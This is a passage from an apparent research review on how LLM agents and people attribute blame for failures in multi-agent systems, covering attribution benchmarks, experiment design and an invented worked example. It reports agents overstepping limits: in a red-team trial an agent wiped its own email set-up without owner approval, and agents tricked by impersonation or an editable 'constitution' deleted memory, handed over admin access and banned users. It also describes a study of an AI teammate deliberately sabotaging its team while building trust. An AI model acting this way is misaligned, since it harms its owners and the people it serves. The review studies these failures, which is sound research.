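Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a different rule for their own set of 220 failed jobs. They blame the step at which failure became inevitable, taking each agent's role into account. If one agent invents a fact and a later agent whose job is to check facts misses it, they blame the checker. Under this rule, C would be to blame for the shutdown if C was supposed to check the total before the service accepted the draws. The usual test ignores such duties, although they matter a great deal when people assign blame for unintended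 harm.

Chen and colleagues' log-reading agent named the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. When they hid the inputs each agent had received, such as prompts and messages, these figures fell to 56% and 19%. An observer who sees what an agent did but not what it was told to do is therefore more likely to blame the wrong agent. Chen and colleagues also estimate that developers can't reliably assign fault in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, because the logs contain only outputs.

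*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that newer models do better on Who&When. The short logs average 9 steps and the long ones 29. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Short logs: agent | Short logs: step | Long logs: agent | Long logs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62 | 51 | 57 | 25 |
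| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65 | 52 | 68 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57 | 43 | 68 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62 | 46 | 79 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67 | 51 | 82 | 36 |

Naming the agent is easier partly because one agent may take many of the steps, so a model can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 differ by a single case in naming the step on the long logs.

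Zheng and colleagues say that these models only modestly outperform much smaller ones on the long logs, and they doubt that size alone will solve the problem. But their figures suggest more than a modest gap, since the small models named the right step in 0% to 11% of the long logs and the large ones in 25% to 39%.

Zheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to find the failed step from small models' internal activity. For Qwen 7B, the classifier found the right step in 48% of short logs, while the model's answers were right at most 14% of the time. The researchers conclude that models' internal activity contains more information about the failure than their answers do. But the classifier, unlike the model, was trained on labelled examples, so it may have picked up the annotators' habits, such as where in a log they tend to place the error.

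### When experts disagree

All these scores assume that each failure has one correct culprit. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., March 2026) tested that assumption. The researchers hired three specialists, each with at least five years' experience in AI, to read 289 logs. Working separately, the specialists marked every step they thought had helped cause the failure, and wrote down what was wrong with it and what the agent should have done. The researchers gave them no rule for choosing between steps.

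All three specialists marked only 16% of the steps that at least one of them marked. Two marked another 28%, and only one marked the remaining 56%. They often disagreed because they had different ideas of how the job should have been done. One specialist might expect an agent to search the web first and fault it for writing code, while another would accept either approach.

Chen and colleagues' experts agreed more. Their first independent labels had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The two results aren't directly comparable, but the instructions probably explain much of the difference, because Chen and colleagues asked for one answer and said how to choose it. A shared rule helps people agree even if the rule is wrong. For example, experts who all follow the earliest-step convention would agree that A is to blame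 for the shutdown just because A's name comes first.

In and colleagues therefore ranked the steps in each log by how many specialists had marked them. To get a similar ranking from each model, they had it read each log three times and ranked the steps by how often it marked them. A score of 1 means the model's ranking matches the specialists', and mistakes near the top of the list lower the score the most. The long logs average 33 steps and the short ones 8.

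| Model | Long logs | Short logs |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| o3-mini | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

Combining models from different companies helped a little. The best mixture of three scored 0.50 on the long logs, and another mixture scored 0.82 on the short ones. GPT-5.1 graded the models' reasons against the specialists' and gave average marks between 6.1 and 8.3 out of 10. Some of the answers it graded were its own, but the models' ranking stayed much the same with two other graders.

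In and colleagues conclude that models seemed bad at failure attribution mainly because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer. This is partly convincing, because a model that picks a step that one of three specialists also picked shouldn't get zero. But a ranking score of 0.44 and an accuracy of 30% measure different things, so the higher number doesn't show that the older tests were unfair. In and colleagues also compare the models with random ranking, not with a person. Scoring each specialist against the other two would show how well a person does. The newer models in Zheng and colleagues' test name about half the failed steps in short logs under the old single-answer rule, so weak models probably explain some of the earlier failures.

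The specialists' disagreement limits which model answers can be marked wrong. When all three specialists fault the same step, a model that overlooks it has probably made a mistake. When only one does, it makes more sense to test whether models split in the same way as people. Even unanimous labels don't distinguish an agent that ruined a job deliberately from one that did so by mistake.

### Mistakes about owners, authority and motives

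In the benchmarks, everyone is assumed to know who the agents are and what each may do. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a trial in which neither was clear. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty researchers tried to confuse or break a small group of agents running on the models Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, used email and could talk to people and other agents on a chat server.

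In one case, an agent called Ash agreed to keep a secret for a researcher who was not its owner. She then asked it to delete the email containing the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it wiped its own email set-up with her approval. Another agent later put Ash on a list of "arrests" for deleting confidential information without authorisation, and described this as credential theft.

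This is a rare record of one agent spontaneously blaming another, and the accusation was mostly wrong. Ash hadn't stolen anything, the email was still on the provider's server, and the person whose secret it was had asked for the deletion. But Ash had done something wrong that the other agent didn't accuse it of. Its owner had not approved the wipe, and he had to reinstall the system.

Other mistakes were about authority. A researcher switched to the owner's display name, and Ash detected the impersonation because the account's ID number had not changed. When the researcher tried again in a new private channel, Ash accepted the researcher as the owner, deleted its own memory files and handed over administrative access. An observer who read only the second conversation might conclude that the owner had ordered the damage.

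Ash also punished people because someone else had accused them. A researcher persuaded it to adopt a "constitution" that he could edit, then added a list of banned members and their supposed offences. When asked to enforce the bans, Ash removed people from the server. Those removals followed the researcher's list, so it would be a mistake to count them as Ash's own judgements of blame.

Ash's acceptance of blame was no more reliable. It had published six researchers' names without their consent, and one of them complained. Ash apologised and offered to remove his name. The researcher rejected each remedy as too little, and Ash went on to delete names from its memory and agree to leave the server. It changed its mind at once when its owner said the server was Ash's own. Its concessions seem to have depended on pressure rather than on a settled view of how much harm it had done. When agents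 in a study accept a share of the blame, it is therefore worth checking whether anyone has just accused them.

Two agents can also interpret the same person's request differently. A researcher separately asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused, while Mira trusted the research context and complied. When the agents discussed the request, Doug described it as an attempt to probe their systems, and Mira soon agreed and promised to refuse next time. Doug was broadly right, since the researchers were testing the agents' limits. But Mira changed its view after hearing Doug's, so their opinions were no longer independent evidence about the researcher. Shapira and colleagues found no lasting record of the new policy in Mira's memory files.

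Observers sometimes misidentify who is responsible before they consider motive. An agent called Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself and took about six minutes to correct the mistake. The owner made a similar mistake when two agents seemed stuck in an endless exchange. The owner panicked and took Flux down, but a person had been prompting the agents every few messages.

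Shapira and colleagues looked for weaknesses and say they did not estimate how often agents fail. Their cases show that these mistakes can happen, which matters for anyone designing a measure, but not whether agents misjudge one another more often than people do.

### A saboteur with a known aim

In *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs*, Musaffar, Singh and Bullo (2026) could check every verdict because they knew when an AI teammate was working against its team. They used records of 25 teams, each with three people and an AI assistant. Each team answered 25 trivia questions. The AI suggested answers but sent no chat messages, and the people decided how much weight to give each member. The AI tried to help for the first 10 rounds, then followed a strategy designed to make the team do badly for the other 15, which included giving good answers to win trust. Across all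 the teams, it attacked in 260 of those 375 later rounds.

Language models then classified the AI as helpful or malicious based on part of a game. With ten rounds, OpenAI's o3 was right 82% of the time, GPT-4.1 81%, and GPT-4o 51%, which is no better than guessing. With five rounds, o3 and GPT-4.1 did about as well, but GPT-4.1-mini, answering without reasoning first, classified every sample as helpful. With one round, no model detected any attack unless the researchers had trained it on examples.

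After training on just 50 single rounds, GPT-4.1-mini caught every attack but also raised false alarms in about 18% of harmless rounds. Accuracy peaked at about 78% when the system waited for three suspicious rounds before accusing the AI. Waiting makes sense here because a series of wrong answers is stronger evidence of sabotage than a single one.

The test may be easier than it sounds. Musaffar and colleagues say they withheld the correct answers, but the prompt in their appendix lists the correct option for each round. A model with that list could do fairly well by counting the AI's mistakes. The models also read the players' chat, so they may have relied on the players' own suspicions. The helpful rounds always came first, so anything else that changed during a game could have revealed that the AI had stopped helping.

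The choice of verdicts was also narrow. The prompt defined a malicious AI as one that gave wrong answers on purpose to sabotage the team, and a normal AI as one that tried to help, even if it was sometimes wrong. These definitions separate sabotage from honest error but leave out an AI that harms the team for its own gain, so success on this task doesn't show that a model can tell greed from spite.

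Musaffar and colleagues call the models' reluctance to accuse a "benign bias", the opposite of what Anthropic saw in its coding agents. In another experiment, Anthropic also found too much trust. An agent chose between options using reports from four scripted scouts, without being warned that one of them sometimes lied. As that scout lied more often, Mythos 5 still made the right choice about 85% of the time, but the Sonnet models fell to 62%. These scores measure only whether the agent chose well, and an agent can learn to ignore a scout without deciding whether it is dishonest or just mistaken.

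The coding agents had lost work of their own, while the models reading the trivia games were bystanders. That might explain the difference, much as people in actor-observer asymmetry explain the same failure differently depending on their role. But the models, prompts and evidence also differed. A cleaner test would be to show an uninvolved copy of a Claude model the log that one of the coding agents had seen just before its first accusation, and ask it why the other agents had interfered.

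## Giving the same test to people and software agents

People and models, like the coding agents and the models that read the trivia games, are hard to compare because their tasks and evidence often differ. Suppose people rate A's blame for the shutdown at 70 out of 100 and a model rates it at 50. This is a difference in attribution only if both had the same information about A and interpreted the question and the scale in the same way. Otherwise, the gap might come from differences in the test setup, such as the payment, the prompt or the rating slider.

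### What points mean to a model

Promising a model money seems to make little difference to its accuracy. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure effort, such as adding numbers or solving a small sudoku. Neither a promise of pay for each correct answer nor an instruction to behave like a human participant had a detectable effect on accuracy. The models already got every addition right, so the promise couldn't have helped there, but they solved only 25% of the sudokus and could have improved a lot.

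Offering a model an outcome it prefers, instead of money, doesn't seem to work as a reward either. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven language models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and worked out each model's ranking. They then asked the models for essays, translations and other writing, and said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Blind judges, also language models, preferred work done for a high-ranked outcome to work done for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is about chance. The judges could recognise better work, because when a model was urged to do its best, they preferred the result to the ordinary version 76.8% of the time. Offering to fund something harmful made the work worse, so a stated consequence can still affect a model.

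The size of the payoffs can also affect choices, even though multiplying every payoff in a game by 100 should not change how it is played. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs from a hundredth to a thousand times the original. Cooperation changed with the scale, often in opposite directions in different models. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing the payment scheme from the prompt lowered GPT's score for consistent economic choices by only 0.004, while larger stakes lowered Qwen's substantially.

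Stakes affect people as well, usually modestly. Researchers can pay a person the same £1 whether the screen shows 1 point or 100, but a model is given only the number. A "costly" sanction therefore takes money from a paid person but only lowers a number for a model. Paying the model wouldn't fix this, but researchers can leave some people unpaid. If paid and unpaid people judge A alike, payment probably doesn't explain a gap between people and the model. If they judge A differently, the unpaid group is the fairer comparison.

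### How many participants a model is worth

Runs of one model share the same training, unlike people, who each bring a different history to their judgement of A. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) accepts that separate runs can be independent draws from one model's range of answers. But treating them as separate participants exaggerates the sample size and makes confidence intervals too narrow.

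The exaggeration can be enormous. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026), two runs of the same question on two small models were worth only 1.00 to 1.07 independent observations. The usual formula for the effective number of observations is

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where n is the number of runs and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same question. A correlation of 0.865 gives the figure of 1.07 for two runs. At that correlation, a thousand runs would be worth about 1.16. Writing more versions of the story is much more useful than running one version again.

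*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) suggests averaging each model's answers, using statistics that group the answers by model, or resampling whole models. If a study has only a few models, its results describe only those models. The agents in the foraging study, for example, all used Llama-3.3-70B. The standard error of their egocentric bias was 0.003, half that for people, mostly because the agents were so alike. This small error doesn't show whether another model would have the same bias.

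The human sample also needs checking for answers generated by AI models. Belotti and colleagues calculate that, at 25 cents per correct answer, someone who secretly used any of their 23 models would earn more than the model cost to run. If some online participants paste in a model's answers, people and models will look more alike than they are.

### Wording, personas and scales

Small changes in a prompt's wording can move a model's answer from one end of a scale to the other. In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) asked seven models to choose how many units to draw from a shared resource, from 0 to 30. The prompt included a suggested draw, followed by one of four sentences. The table shows how likely four of the models were to choose a suggested draw of 26, which is not the best choice for either the model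 itself or the group.

| Description of the suggested draw | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-selected, but the model can change it | 98% | 27% | 27% | 1% |
| Pre-filled, and the model may keep it or choose another | 92% | 88% | 90% | 0% |
| Shown by default, but the model should select whatever it prefers | 97% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Suggested by the system, but the model should choose its preferred number | 100% | 38% | 90% | 0% |

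GPT-5.1 and Llama hardly reacted to the wording here. But when the suggested draw was 18, the amount a self-interested player would take, Llama's figure fell from 99% with the first sentence to 0% with the third. Wording may therefore affect a model's answers to one question but not another.

Raihani and Bell's rating sliders started at a pre-filled answer of 50. Mentioning that starting value in a prompt may pull a model towards the middle more or less than the slider pulls a person. The foraging agents usually chose the midpoint even without a pre-filled answer, so a small gap between two of a model's average ratings may hide a larger difference in judgement. It is safer to give neither people nor models a starting value and to repeat the test with the scale reversed.

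Personas create a different problem, because adding a few lines to the prompt can change whether a model takes more or less risk than people do. Playing alone, people in the foraging game chose an average location of 4.94, where higher numbers are riskier. Llama averaged 4.26 without a persona and 5.48 with the personas that the researchers assigned.

Personas also don't always have the effect their wording suggests. With no payoff larger than 1, all five models in Han and colleagues' game cooperated more when told "You are selfish" than when told "You are cooperative". Cuhel, Za and Panos found in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* that the same instruction to be "rational" had opposite effects on different models. In *Can Machines Think Like Humans?* (2024), Ma gave models human identities in dictator games and found that this did not make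 them behave like people. Personas may make a model's answers more varied, but the variety comes from whoever wrote the personas. The main comparison should therefore use the model without a persona.

### Games a model may have read about

The test may also be in a model's training data. Ma points out that benchmark questions can end up in the training data of later models, and famous games presumably do too. Decades of papers describe how people play the dictator game, so a model could give a typical human answer by reproducing those descriptions.

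*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites replications in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects in published psychology experiments, but only 46% to 63% of the interactions. In an interaction, the effect of one factor depends on another, such as when intent matters more after a shutdown than when the service stays up. GPT-4 may have done better on main effects because it remembered them from summaries of the studies, which tend to mention them. But interactions are also harder to guess and harder to replicate in people.

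*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues that models cannot simulate people in situations too far from their training data. This suggests giving people and models both a familiar game and an unfamiliar one with the same structure but a new story and new numbers. If a model agrees with people only on the familiar game, that agreement may come from memorized training data. Alternatively, the model may have misunderstood the new game's rules, so both versions need questions that check understanding.

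### Whether stated blame predicts action

Researchers often collect blame ratings to predict something else, such as retaliation. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested when models' self-reports predict their behaviour. They gave 11 models a questionnaire about a specific behaviour, such as how carefully the model intended to play a card game, and then a task that measured that behaviour. The table shows the average correlation between the models' answers and their behaviour in the task.

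| Behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting confidence accurately | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Going along with others' answers | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Taking risks in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Avoiding stereotypes | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Each row uses one measure from the questionnaire. Across all the questionnaire's measures, excluding the stereotype task, the correlation within one conversation averaged 0.40, about as high as in people. In separate conversations, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama-3.3-70B, still had a clearly positive correlation across the tasks. In the stereotype task, models that reported a stronger intention to avoid bias gave more biased answers.

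The correlation for going along with others disappeared because the questionnaire had changed the behaviour. Models gave fairly similar reports in both set-ups, but what they did after answering the questionnaire was unrelated to what they did without it. Asking for a blame rating could likewise affect a later sanction, much as Liu and colleagues' question about feelings increased punishment. Personas made the models' reports more stable but did not restore the correlation between reports and behaviour in any of the other nine models.

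These questionnaires were about the model's own intentions, so they are only indirect evidence about blame. Llama-3.3-70B was one of the two models whose reports still predicted their behaviour across conversations, but in the foraging game, a closer test of blame, its responsibility ratings had little to do with how much it compromised.

Better questions may not make questionnaires predict how models behave. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing too often. Wordiness was the only measured trait on which the models' answers matched their behaviour. Jung et al. (2026), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, found that scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality did not match behaviour either, and sometimes suggested the opposite of what the models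 did. Observed choices may predict behaviour better. Cuhel and colleagues used models' choices in 5 to 10 trial scenarios to predict their behaviour in new ones, and explained about half of the variation.

A sanction is evidence of blame only if it changes with what the target did. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), models contributed to a shared pot and could then pay to punish one another, but they punished the wrong players. The models that did this most started in the first round, before anyone had punished them, so they weren't retaliating.

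### One game for people and models

No preprint appears to report a study in which people and current models played the same paid commons game and both answered questions about intent, though such a study may exist elsewhere. The foraging study comes closest, but its players do not share a stock that can run out or rate each other's motives. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), a model shares a resource with a scripted partner. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) includes a ten-player game with a shared pool, but its human figures come from older studies.

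The shutdown example could serve as the missing game. Each judge, whether a person or a model, plays C. Everyone knows that B will draw 4 units and C will draw 2. A requests either 2 or 6 units. A coin toss then sets the day's limit at 10 or 12 units. Players earn 10 points per unit if the service stays up and nothing if it shuts down.

If A draws 2, the total is 8 and the service is safe, so A earns 20 points. If A draws 6, the total is 12, and A has an even chance of earning 60 points or nothing, which averages 30. A greedy player would therefore draw 6 while still hoping that the service stays up.

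Sometimes a fault turns a request for 2 into a draw of 6. This gives four conditions, and in all of them the log reads 6, 4, 2:

| | Limit of 10 | Limit of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| A requested 6 | Deliberate overdraw, shutdown | Deliberate overdraw, no shutdown |
| A requested 2 | Accidental overdraw, shutdown | Accidental overdraw, no shutdown |

Researchers randomly assign each judge to a condition. When A is a program, they write its request into the code. When A is a person, they can record people playing A in advance and pick a request that fits the condition. Researchers can then truthfully tell judges whether A is human or software, which Godazgar and colleagues' design did not allow.

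Judges see the request, the draws and the outcome. They first say whether A meant to draw 6, and they receive a bonus if they are correct. They then rate A's self-interest, harmful intent and blame on separate scales from 0 to 100. If researchers programmed A only to maximise its own points, a high harmful-intent rating is a mistake. If A is a person, the request shows that the overdraw was deliberate but not whether A also wanted to hurt someone.

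Finally, C can spend up to 6 points to take five times as many from A. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) used the same ratio with models but offered only a fixed penalty of 30 points, so the models couldn't express mild blame. Each player has 50 points that a shutdown doesn't affect, so A always has something to lose. Half of the judges choose the sanction before they give ratings. In some runs, the model gives the ratings and the sanction in separate conversations, to show whether one answer influences the other.

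A earns the same whether or not the overdraw was deliberate, so a wish to even out payoffs can't explain a heavier sanction for a deliberate overdraw. That wish could distort the effect of the outcome on sanctions, however, because A ends with 110 points and C with 70 when the service stays up, but both end with 50 after a shutdown.

When software plays A, someone else needs to receive its points. Kirchkamp and Strobel gave a computer's earnings to a participant who had no say in its choice, and the same arrangement would work here. But judges might then be more lenient to protect an innocent person. Having the human A also play on someone else's behalf would remove this difference between the human and software versions.

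The label may affect judges' responses for reasons other than blame. The accidental overdraw with no shutdown helps to detect this, because A did nothing wrong and nobody lost anything. If judges still treat the software A worse, they probably have a negative attitude to programs in general. Cuhel and colleagues found that models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices they expected to match their own as with a copy of themselves. A model judge that goes easy on a software A may therefore expect it to behave similarly, rather than favour software as such.

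Because the judges see A's request, this version mainly tests how much weight they give intent once they know it. To test whether judges can infer intent, researchers could show them a record of the request that is wrong one time in five. If the two requests are equally common, even a perfect judge, human or model, would identify the request correctly only 80% of the time.

### A worked example with invented data

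Suppose the game produced these average blame ratings. All the figures are invented.

| Condition | People (invented) | Model (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate, shutdown | 80 | 70 |
| Deliberate, no shutdown | 55 | 40 |
| Accidental, shutdown | 45 | 62 |
| Accidental, no shutdown | 15 | 30 |
| Average | 48.75 | 50.5 |

The overall averages are less than 2 points apart, so a study that compared only those would conclude that the model blames A about as much as people do. The effect of intent is the average for the two deliberate conditions minus the average for the two accidental ones:

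People: (80 + 55)/2 − (45 + 15)/2 = 37.5

Model: (70 + 40)/2 − (62 + 30)/2 = 9

The effect of the outcome is the average with a shutdown minus the average without one:

People: (80 + 45)/2 − (55 + 15)/2 = 27.5

Model: (70 + 62)/2 − (40 + 30)/2 = 31

The outcome affects blame ratings about equally for people and the model, but intent affects people's ratings about four times as much as the model's. People blame A more for a deliberate overdraw that did no damage than for an accident that shut the service down (55 against 45), while the model blames A more for the accident (62 against 40). If the model were used to settle a dispute, it would blame an agent whose faulty connection caused a shutdown more than one that deliberately took too much but did no damage.

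The model's ratings run from 30 to 70 and people's from 15 to 80, but this difference in range can't explain the results. Compressing people's ratings would shrink both effects in proportion, yet the model's outcome effect is slightly larger than people's. Compression would also keep the four conditions in the same order.

A more serious possibility is that the model often misread what A had requested. Suppose it weighs intent and outcome exactly as people do, but identifies A's intention correctly only 62% of the time. Its average rating for a deliberate overdraw with a shutdown would then be

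0.62 × 80 + 0.38 × 45 = 66.7

because in 38% of runs it would treat the overdraw as an accident. The same calculation for all four conditions gives ratings very close to the model's:

| Condition | Model (invented) | People's weights, with 38% of intentions misread |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate, shutdown | 70 | 67 |
| Deliberate, no shutdown | 40 | 40 |
| Accidental, shutdown | 62 | 58 |
| Accidental, no shutdown | 30 | 30 |

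The blame ratings alone therefore can't show whether the model gives intent less weight than people do or fails to recognize it. Researchers should first check the model's answers to the question about what A meant to do. If those answers are nearly always right, the model gives intent less weight. If they are right about 62% of the time, the model probably misread the record, and a clearer log might remove most of the difference.

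Next, researchers should check whether the result holds when the story is reworded. Suppose they write 20 versions of the story and run each 50 times, and the model's intent effect averages 9 with a standard deviation of 12 between versions. The 95% confidence interval is then about 3 to 15. Wrongly treating the 1,000 runs as 1,000 participants, with a standard deviation of 15 in each condition, would give an interval of about 7 to 11. In this example, even the wider interval is far below people's 37.5. But the same mistake could make a 5-point difference between two models look certain when the correct analysis would not detect it.

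If the difference remains after both checks, the motive ratings can help explain it. After an accidental shutdown, a model might rate A's self-interest and harmful intent near zero and still give A 62 for blame, which would mean it judges accidents harshly. If it rated harmful intent at 60, it would be attributing a motive that the record contradicts, even if it had correctly answered that A did not mean to draw 6. Removing the mention of payment, or multiplying all the points by 10, would then show whether either pattern depends on the stakes.

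The sanctions need to be analyzed separately from the blame ratings. In the trembling-hand game, people's payments depended much more on the result than on the allocator's intention, so people who rate blame mainly by intent may still punish mainly by outcome. Researchers who compared people's ratings with a model's sanctions could mistake this difference between rating and punishing for a difference between people and models.
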